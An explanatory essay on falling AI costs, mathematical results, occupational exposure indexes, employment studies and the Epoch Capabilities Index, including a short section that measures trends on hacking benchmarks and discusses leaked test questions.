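The cost of running AI models has fallen by much more than half each year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest, at about 75-fold a year, when a score has just been reached for the first time, and the rate slows to about fivefold a year after two years.

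*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, a five- to tenfold fall each year. Both figures are based on the prices customers pay, so some of the fall may come from companies selling below cost to win business.

In the example above, a 13-fold fall in price would cut the cost of the $2 run to about 15 cents. The success rate needed to make delegating worthwhile would drop from 22% to 17% for the task with the short check, and from 72% to 67% for the task with the long one. Even if the AI were free, it would have to succeed two times in three on the second task, so a year of falling prices does little to make delegating worthwhile when the work takes long to check.

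Cost has not held back progress on longer tasks that a computer can mark. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the cost of AI runs with that of a person doing the same task. The length of task that AI could complete doubled about every three months, even when the analysis counted only runs that cost far less than human labour. One weakness of the analysis is that AI may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length.

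### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good test of the verifiability argument because a computer can check that each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones, if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. In December 2026, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had settled 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude, and the Lean community verified the proof.

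Long chains of reasoning were not an obstacle, contrary to the 2017 rubric. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about advanced AI, predicts in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the same methods will make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test".

The costs fit the theory as well. In August 2026 an early version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten open problems with about $2,000 of computing at the company's public prices, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In October OpenAI released solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to its system. Each solution took about three hours of computing on average, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). A 9% success rate, far too low for most office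 work, is workable here because a failure leaves the problem open, with nothing for anyone to redo by hand, and checking a formal proof costs almost nothing.

However, only 127 of the 372 solutions came with code that a computer could check. For the rest, people have to read the argument, and many of the papers run to more than 100 pages. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, all from a group without Lean proofs (thezvi, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). Without a formal proof, checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

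People still need to check that a formal proof proves the right statement. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers set AI agents to work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026. Some were valid proofs of the wrong statement because someone had translated the question into Lean incorrectly (Tom's Guide, *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*). Counts of solved problems can also mislead by including old results. The list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős recorded 111 as newly solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years before (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

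It is even harder to judge what the solutions are worth. Mathematicians still have to do this themselves, even when a computer can confirm that a theorem is true. METR, which tests AI systems, concluded in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) that mathematical discovery had probably sped up, but that the value of AI's contribution was difficult to measure. After OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the AI companies might close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have since added their names.

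AI models do worse on work that a computer cannot score. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, not even the two models that lead its index of benchmark scores (*Our latest work*, 2026). These results come from one employer, and difficulty of checking may not fully explain them, because real work differs from mathematics in many other ways. The gap may also be narrowing, since METR reported the same month that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

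Verifiability seems to be only part of the explanation. WeirdML, a test of unusual programming problems, is easy to mark automatically, yet Epoch AI found no speed-up in progress on it after reasoning models arrived. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. There may also be too little early data to detect a change. Still, AI performance on a checkable task probably improves fastest when a company trains for it, and companies have explicitly targeted mathematics and programming.

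Image generation has improved even though no computer can certify that a picture looks real. People could pick out pictures from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but they recognise pictures from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. Developers had billions of real photographs to learn from, and the availability of plentiful examples was already on the 2018 list.

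### When one step resists automation

An AI system can do a task extremely well and still change the whole job only a little. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (October 2026), dynomight wrote that AI often did in minutes what used to take hours, yet had made them only about 50% more productive. Doing mathematics also means coming up with ideas for theorems, writing them down and reorganising the result until it is clear, and AI is still bad at some of these steps. Similarly, a plane that flew ten times faster would not make the journey from London to Rome ten times shorter, because passengers would still have to get to the airport and wait.

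If AI speeds up a share *s* of a job by a factor *f*, the job takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*f* of its former time. If AI speeds up a third of the work tenfold, for example, the job takes 70% as long and output per hour rises by 43%. Even if AI did that third instantly, output per hour would rise by only 50%. The mathematician's estimate is what we would expect if AI had taken over about a third of the work and left the rest unchanged.

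Most occupations include many tasks that could contain such a step. Li and colleagues count an average of 18.5 O\*NET tasks per occupation. If AI could do any given task with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it could do all 18 tasks of a typical occupation only about 15% of the time. The true figure would be higher, because success on one task makes success on similar ones more likely. But a job can easily survive the automation of most of its tasks, and Epoch AI's review notes that the remaining tasks then become more important because workers shift their time to them.

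Employers can sometimes redesign work to remove the difficult step. In mathematics, that step may be understanding the results, which dynomight considers part of the work and a limit on its speed. Dynomight says only "maybe" to removing people altogether, but thinks mathematics could go much faster even with a person involved. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt imagines, but does not predict, a future in which AI far surpasses people at mathematics and progress stalls anyway.

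Harmful work has difficult steps too. Finding a software flaw is fairly verifiable, because an agent can often show that the flaw is real by crashing the program. METR found that AI accounted for most of the increase in reported flaws in 2026 for cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used open-source programs. But databases of flaws that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly than databases of known flaws. Attackers still have to turn a flaw into a working attack, choose a victim and profit from the break-in. Some of the gap may be due to delay, and the databases omit attacks that nobody noticed.

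## Can test scores show which occupations will be affected?

No benchmark tests whether an AI system can be an accountant or a nurse. To link test scores to jobs, economists need a description of what each job involves, and most take it from O\*NET. This database lists each occupation's tasks. It also rates how important each of 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension, deductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness, is to the job and what level the job requires. An exposure index combines this information with an estimate of what AI can do to give every occupation a score.

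Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for that work. A high score doesn't mean that jobs will disappear. Radiologists and translators both do work that AI can speed up, yet the number of American radiologists grew while many translators earned less.

### From benchmarks to abilities to jobs

In *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2018) estimated how far separate fields of AI, such as image recognition and translation, had advanced between 2010 and 2015. They used results recorded by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They then linked the fields to the 52 abilities and the abilities to occupations, so a job got a high score if it relied on abilities close to the fast-moving fields. They checked the scores against the government's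 2016 update of its occupational descriptions. A new description can show that a job has changed, but not that AI was the reason.

Rates of progress on different tests are hard to compare. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by about 14 percentage points between 2012 and 2017, while the best score on the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath rose by 78 points in under a year. The gain in mathematics does not necessarily matter five times as much to workers. Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, also object that the 2018 method fitted a straight line to each benchmark, although scores often jump after a breakthrough.

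The same team's later index, in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021), leaves out the speed of progress. The team chose ten applications of AI in which the foundation had recorded progress since 2010, including strategy games, image recognition, reading comprehension and translation. They asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, how closely each application was related to each ability, and turned the answers into ratings between 0 and 1. An ability's exposure, *A*, is the sum of its ten ratings. An occupation's exposure is

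Σ (*A* × *L* × *I*) / Σ (*L* × *I*),

where the sums run over the 52 abilities, *L* is the level of the ability that the job requires and *I* is the ability's importance. This is a weighted average of the abilities' exposures.

Suppose a job needs only two abilities, written comprehension with an exposure of 0.9 and stamina with an exposure of 0.2, out of a maximum of 1. Each ability's weight is its level times its importance. If comprehension has level 4 and importance 3, and stamina has level 2 and importance 2, their weights are 12 and 4. The job scores (0.9 × 12 + 0.2 × 4) / 16 = 0.725. A job with the reverse weights scores 0.375. The published scores are then rescaled so that the average occupation gets zero, so they can only be used to compare occupations with one another.

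Dividing by the total weight stops a job from scoring high just because it needs many abilities. Without this step, surgeons had the third-highest exposure and physicists the fourth. Dividing moved physicists to 61st and surgeons to 387th. Surgeons fell further because they also need many physical abilities that have little to do with AI. In the final ranking, genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries ranked highest, and dancers ranked lowest.

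Benchmarks affect this index only through the choice of the ten applications. The formula has no term for how high scores are or how fast they rose, so a system could go from 5% to 98% on a mathematics test without changing any occupation's exposure score. Felten and colleagues deliberately left progress out because they wanted a forward-looking measure of exposure. Unlike Frey and Osborne, they did not try to estimate the probability that machines will replace workers.

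*How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) adapted the index by giving language modelling a weight of 1 and the other nine applications a weight of 0. The new scores correlated almost perfectly with the old ones (0.979), but only four of the old top 20 occupations remained in the top 20. Telemarketers now ranked first, followed by several kinds of university teacher. Many occupations near the top probably have almost equal scores, so a small change reorders them.

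The high correlation suggests that the choice of AI tests has little effect on an index of this kind. The survey respondents linked all ten applications mainly with cognitive and sensory abilities, so any mixture of them gives office jobs higher scores. Weighting the ten by their speed of progress would probably not change the overall ranking much.

*Benchmarking the Future of Work* (Gulati, 2025) returns to benchmark progress, with an index that links score trends on language, reasoning, vision and combined text-and-image tests to the same 52 abilities, and then to occupations. Unlike the 2021 index, it can change as scores rise, and Gulati proposes using it to forecast where pressure to automate will appear. Using it still requires comparing gains on quite different tests and assuming that a system that improves on a test has gained the ability a worker uses.

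### Research activity, patents and time saved

Because scores on different tests are hard to compare, Tolan and colleagues counted research activity instead. They used worker surveys and O\*NET to estimate how much workers in 119 occupations do each of 59 tasks, from lifting people to calculating prices. Six annotators marked which of 14 cognitive abilities each task requires, and an ability counted if at least two annotators marked it. For example, writing an email requires two abilities and resolving a conflict requires seven. AI researchers then marked the abilities that each of 328 benchmarks requires. An ability's AI intensity is its share of the research activity on these benchmarks, and an occupation scores high if it relies mostly on abilities with high intensity.

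This measure shows where researchers are working, and Tolan and colleagues acknowledge that breakthroughs do not always come where the effort is greatest. They also found that some of the busiest areas of AI research, such as visual and auditory processing, matched tasks that take up comparatively little labour in advanced economies. Researchers can therefore put a great deal of work into a benchmark, and make rapid gains on it, without affecting many jobs.

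The economist Michael Webb's 2020 index, as Tolan and colleagues describe it, measures the overlap between the text of AI patents and O\*NET task descriptions. It uses neither abilities nor benchmarks. An occupation scores high if inventors have patented AI for things its workers do.

The most influential index for language models does not use test scores either. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) explains how the answers become scores. A task scores 1 if a general AI system could halve the time by itself, *δ* (normally one half) if the system would first need extra software, links to a company's data, or the ability to interpret images, and 0 if it could not halve the time even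 with that help. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks, which Mouchel and colleagues weight by their share of working time.

Suppose a clerk spends 30% of the week on tasks that AI could speed up directly and 40% on tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software. The clerk's exposure is 0.3 + 0.4*δ*, where *δ* is the weight given to the second group of tasks. Exposure is 0.5 at the usual weight of 0.5, and it ranges from 0.3 when *δ* is 0 to 0.7 when *δ* is 1.

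### How many workers are exposed?

Mouchel and colleagues tested how much such choices affect the result. They had seven open-weight models rate all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O\*NET. Each model read recent news and research about the task, split the task into smaller steps, and based its rating on the step that took most of the time. They published one version of the ratings that weights the seven models equally and another that weights them to match how people use Claude. The table shows how many millions of American workers are in occupations with exposure above 0.5.

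| Credit for tasks that need extra software (*δ*) | GPT-4's ratings from 2023 | New ratings, equal weights | New ratings, weighted to match Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half (0.5) | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full (1) | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The number of exposed workers in GPT-4's ratings rises more than thirteenfold from the first row to the last, even though the assessment of what AI can do stays the same. GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in the class that needs extra software, while the new raters put 12% to 24% there. Mouchel and colleagues argue that data cannot determine the right value of *δ*, because it depends on what the index is for. A government deciding whom to retrain this year might give little weight to software that does not exist yet, while one planning for the next decade might give it a lot.

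Scores for individual occupations also changed a lot. In the version weighted to match Claude use, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, mostly because their work happens in person or in real time. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The new ratings are not necessarily right, since the seven models that produced them are fairly small and were judging what larger models can do, and there were no human ratings to compare theirs with.

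Exposure scores depend on the rater, even when the instructions are the same. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading models rate the same tasks using the same rubric. The models' average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement between them was as low as 57%.

### Why the indexes rank occupations differently

Indexes built before ChatGPT vary in how closely they match measures built for language models, so an index's age is not a reliable guide to the kind of AI it reflects. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.833 between Felten's 2021 index and a measure built for language models. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) found that Webb's patent index, which also predates ChatGPT, has almost no correlation with Felten's index (0.03) or with Eloundou's, which was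 built for language models (−0.03).

Rai's explanation is that the scores depend more on how they were built than on the technology. Felten's survey respondents and Eloundou's GPT-4 both judged how well AI fits an ability or a task, and both gave high ratings mostly to mental work. Webb's score is based on patents and is only weakly related to how much mental work a job involves. If Rai is right, a study that finds a change in "exposed" jobs may have found a change in office jobs that AI did not necessarily cause. Rai showed that Webb's index avoids this fault, but not that it measures AI exposure any better.

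Some of the difference does come from the technology. A patent index from 2020 could only reflect what inventors were patenting when language models could do far less. An index based on abilities is also less detailed than one based on tasks. Telemarketers and English teachers both rely on language, so both rank near the top of Felten's 2023 list. Eloundou's method rates each task separately, so marking an essay and keeping order in a classroom can get different scores.

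*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compared seven sets of exposure estimates and found that they differed markedly depending on their assumptions, so it averaged five of the most recent sets. Averaging reduces errors peculiar to one set, but it cannot remove a bias towards mental work that most of them share.

Investors seem to have a quite different view of which occupations AI affects. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured how closely each company's share price moved with growth in the use of AI, then converted the results into scores for occupations. Existing exposure indexes explained less than 2% of the variation in these scores. This is weak evidence against the indexes, because a company can profit from AI whether its workers gain or lose.

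### Does exposure predict who uses AI?

Felten and colleagues reported in 2021 that their scores had a strong positive correlation with demand for AI skills in job advertisements. More recent tests use data on workers themselves. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) compared an index built from several models' ratings with survey answers from 5,762 workers. Within the same broad class of occupation, the most exposed workers were about 23 percentage points more likely to report using AI than the least exposed. Also adjusting for workers' use of three other technologies reduced the gap to about 15 points, so about a third of the apparent effect of AI exposure reflected the use of technology in general.

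The results are similar for records of Claude use. Across 756 occupations, Eloundou's index has a correlation of 0.64 with the amount of work that people do with Claude, and the best new version by Mouchel and colleagues reaches 0.69. The indexes therefore account for between two-fifths and half of the variation in Claude use between occupations.

The ratings do less well at picking out tasks. Among tasks that the 2023 ratings counted as at least half exposed, those ratings ranked a task that people use Claude for above one that they don't only 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The new ratings did so 64% to 67% of the time. Over all tasks, the 2023 ratings reach 77%, but that comparison favours them because Anthropic's measure of use never counts a task as used if they judged it unexposed.

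### Does exposure predict hiring and pay?

Studies using the early indexes found little effect on occupations as a whole. *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2019) compared advances in AI with changes in pay and employment. It found a small rise in pay and no change in employment in the occupations that AI affected most. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) applied three early indexes, including Felten's and Webb's, to American job advertisements. Workplaces with more tasks exposed to AI advertised more AI jobs and fewer other jobs, but any effect on whole occupations was too small to detect.

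Evidence of an effect on employment has grown since language models spread, mostly for young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in more and less exposed occupations, after removing changes that affected a whole firm. Employment in the more exposed group fell by 16% relative to the less exposed group, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. In the August 2026 revision, which covers millions of workers up to June 2026, the gap is 19%, and it comes mainly from reduced hiring.

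The gap persists when the economists leave out technology firms or control for remote work and interest rates. But it shrinks when they control for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. The gap is also larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the result as an early warning and do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

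Several European studies also find less hiring in exposed jobs:

- In France, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations since late 2022 and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Bertheau (2026), in *L’IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes*. The study behind these figures, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI heavily and other firms.
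- Coface, a credit insurer, and a French jobs observatory studied vacancies in the same country. By the third quarter of 2026, an occupation with 10 percentage points more exposure had 12.4% lower growth in vacancies since ChatGPT's launch than others in its sector, according to IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026). Before the launch there was no significant relationship.
- In Germany, full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations has fallen by 14% since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Yet total employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 1.8%, while it fell by 6.4% in the least exposed, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026).

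Coface found the fall in vacancies at every level of experience, whereas the American payroll data show a gap only for young workers. Both can be true, because a firm that stops advertising for experienced staff may keep those it already employs.

Other studies find little or no effect. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no sign that exposure was related to changes in employment or unemployment. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey of chatbot use in Denmark to official records of pay and hours, and found effects very close to zero. Infobae reports that Eurofound, an EU agency, studied hiring in 27 countries and found that the share of newly hired young people who entered occupations with high AI use rose from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025. It also found that the hiring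 slowdown after 2022 was about the same for young and older workers in those occupations.

The most recent test covers the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey to compare unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 that summer with unemployment in earlier summers, among older graduates, and among young people without degrees. They found no significant rise, even after they counted graduates who wanted a job but were not searching for one.

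Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. A graduate who wanted to be a research analyst but now works in a café is missing from the payrolls of an exposed occupation, but does not count as unemployed. The Eurofound study sorts occupations by how much their workers use AI, while the German study sorts them by how much of their work AI could do. Totals can also hide opposite changes within exposed occupations, which in Germany lost young workers but gained workers overall.

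The choice of index can also change the result. When Yin and colleagues ran the same employment analysis on the three models' ratings, the estimated effect on individuals varied 2.4-fold, and the estimate for counties changed from a significant fall to an insignificant rise. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, however, ran several labour-market analyses with five exposure measures from four papers and got similar findings with each. The 19% gap in the American payroll data also persists with other exposure measures.

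That gap depends on how people use AI as well as on how exposed their occupations are. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where AI mostly does tasks in place of people. Where it mostly helps people with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Felten's, Tolan's and Eloundou's methods score both kinds of occupation highly because they measure whether AI could affect the work, not whether it would replace the worker.

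## Does a high score on one test predict success on another?

The exposure indexes rely on the assumption that a system with a certain ability can use it in many different tasks. Benchmark scores can partly test this assumption. If models that do well on a mathematics test also do well on coding or reading tests, a score on one test is evidence about the others, and perhaps about untested work.

Models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on others. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

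Part of this agreement comes from differences in when the models were released. In a primary school, children with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older. Likewise, a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so scores correlate strongly when a comparison spans many years, whatever the tests measure. Comparing models released within a few months of each other is fairer, and Epoch AI warns that the rankings of such models may vary more between benchmarks.

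*Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this sum accounted for about half of the variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight, and none dominated. Earlier studies disagreed about how many abilities explain the scores. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one from 2023 found a single general factor, while another found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

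### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns this shared factor into a number for each model. It borrows a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as

1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability index equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes on either side of that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an index of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

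A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Suppose one model took tests 1 and 2, and another took tests 2 and 3. Their scores on test 2 show which model is stronger, and that helps to show how hard tests 1 and 3 are. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150.

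In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to develop an early version of an index that rates each model with a single number. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, that number accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The same scores were used to build the index, so this figure overstates how well it would predict results on a new test.

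The index's errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI looked for a second component in the scores and found a weak one. Models that score high on it tend to do relatively well on tests of computer use and relatively poorly on tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The highest scorers were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness".

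The shared factor may reflect one underlying ability, so that whatever improves it improves everything. Or it may reflect many separate abilities that rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. Both would produce almost the same table of scores, but if there is one ability, progress in mathematics is a sign of progress on work that no developer has trained for. If there are many, AI will take over the tasks that companies choose to invest in, and the rest will lag.

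Epoch AI takes "Claudiness" as slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. By mid-2026 Anthropic's models no longer had that weakness, as Claude Fable 5's FrontierMath score shows. The improvement fits either explanation, since Anthropic may have trained specifically for mathematics or may have built a better model overall.

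### From index points to task length

An index value is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers have tried to convert it into a more concrete measure. One candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ho and colleagues found that the index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Single benchmarks accounted for a median of 62%, and two of them, including SWE-bench Verified, gave worse predictions than using no benchmark at all.

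When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The writer Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives the same rule for the 80% time horizon. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, on the index's original scale, is

time horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58),

so the horizon doubles whenever *C* rises by 0.19, because ln 2 / 3.69 ≈ 0.19. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 apart, which equals 20 points on the present one. A rise of 0.19 is therefore about 4.5 points, close to the rule of thumb.

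The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models, according to Epoch AI. If the length of tasks models can do doubles with every five points, 14 points a year gives 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. After a year, models could do tasks about seven times as long. At the older pace, task length would double every ten months and grow about 2.3 times in a year. The 4.3-month doubling time would be 3.9 months at 4.5 points per doubling and 5.1 months at six.

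The rule is a pattern in past results and may not hold for other kinds of work. The index and the time horizon rose over the same years, so they would fit closely even if they were only loosely connected. The time-horizon tasks are also mostly software tasks with a clear pass or fail. Naam compared estimates based on the index with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, AI handled research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google. The estimates from the index were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

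Part of that gap arises because time horizons are based on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Even if that accounts for a full factor of ten, the estimates are still three or four times too long. For real work, the rule is therefore a poor guide to how long a task AI can handle today. The rule's growth rate could still be right, but Naam argues that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than that from June to October 2026.

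### Predicting success from what a problem demands

A model's overall score on a test cannot show which problems it will get right. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, solved 79.8% of the problems in a well-known mathematics competition, but predicting from that score alone would give an easy problem and a very hard one the same chance of success. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate how much of each cognitive ability a problem needs, from 0 to 5 or more. They started from a list of abilities by Tolan and colleagues, who recorded only whether a task needs each one.

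Of the 18 scales, eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five cover branches of knowledge, and two measure how unusual a problem is and how much material it contains. The amount of material matters because a problem can be hard just from having many easy steps. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was out might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for arithmetic. A language model rates the questions using written rubrics, and the researchers checked its ratings against people's. It rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

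The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models and worked out each model's level on every scale. A model with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a problem that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its level on the second scale is only 2 and the problem demands 4. An average score could not explain that failure because it doesn't show the model's level on each scale.

For each model, the team trained a simple program on the ratings and the model's past successes and failures, then tested its predictions on benchmarks left out of the training. For 11 of the models, the program's AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a problem the model solved than to one it failed, and guessing would give 0.5. Predictions based on the ratings were also more accurate than those from methods that learn directly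 from a question's text, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

An accuracy of 0.69 to 0.83 is useful for deciding which model to send a question to, but too low for a firm that must know in advance whether a particular answer will be right. The work, published in *Nature* in April 2026, also used only benchmark questions with answers that someone could mark. An obvious next step would be to rate the tasks in O\*NET on the same scales. The exposure indexes could then compare how much ability a task needs with how much a model has, which they cannot do now.

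### Hacking and hazardous knowledge

If one factor explains most benchmark scores, dangerous skills should improve along with harmless ones. Hacking is the easiest case to examine because it has many benchmarks. The general index includes almost none of them, so Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate cyber index that adds 34 hacking benchmarks. Its method rescales every specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the cyber index cannot show whether hacking skill is growing faster than other skills, but it can reveal a sudden jump.

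In 2026, Epoch AI placed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. It used about 15 benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working attack from a known flaw. None of the 13 reasoning models that set a record on the general index between September 2024 and June 2026 was more than about six weeks ahead of that index's trend line. The comparison is rough because the line was fitted to the same 13 models. Still, a model can apparently get well ahead of the trend in hacking.

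Over a longer period, the two seem to advance at similar rates. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, close to the 4.3 months in the example above. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too.

Scores on ordinary science tests are indirect evidence of what a model knows about hazardous biology and chemistry. GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, has the largest weight of any benchmark in Epoch AI's shared factor. Questions about how toxins act on the body draw on much the same textbooks as questions about how medicines do, so a model that gets better at answering questions about medicines will probably get better at those about toxins. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's level on the knowledge scales depends mostly on its size.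 A larger model trained to help students and scientists should therefore also know more about dangerous subjects, unless the company removes such material from the training data. Scores on tests of the hazardous subjects themselves are stronger evidence, and knowing facts about a pathogen is only part of what someone would need to cause harm.

### Training for the tests, leaked questions and the scale

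Developers can train a model specifically for popular benchmarks, which raises its index without making it equally better at other work. Epoch AI acknowledges this and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do it more than others. If so, the scores of those models understate how far they are behind the leading ones. That matters for misuse because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

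Test questions can also leak into the training data, so that a model remembers an answer instead of working it out. Suppose a model can solve half of a benchmark's problems and has memorised a random fifth of the answers. It scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. Those ten extra percentage points look like two index points of capability on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and five on one as shallow as WeirdML. By the rule of thumb, five index points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon.

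A leak in one test matters less when the index combines dozens of tests, but leaks in many public tests would add up and would also inflate the correlations between their scores. Private questions reduce the problem. Rating problems by how unusual they are, as Zhou and colleagues do, also helps, since a model is less likely to have seen an unusual problem before.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a different objection, that even honest scores show only which model is better, not by how much. Someone who gets six sums out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but it would be odd to call them 50% better. Putting models on the index's even scale does not solve this, because the spacing comes from the formula. For every benchmark, the formula counts a rise from 27% to 50% as the same gain as a rise from 88% to 95%, but the data do not show that these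 are equal improvements in ability.

The objection applies to the claim that the rate of progress more than doubled, from 6 points a year to 14. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and long reasoning appeared in 2024, about when the first reasoning models did. Lewis suggests that the index may have tilted towards what the new models were good at, and notes that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Such a tilt would also explain why Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML, a single test that did not change in this way. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, and a real speed-up from reasoning models would look much the same.

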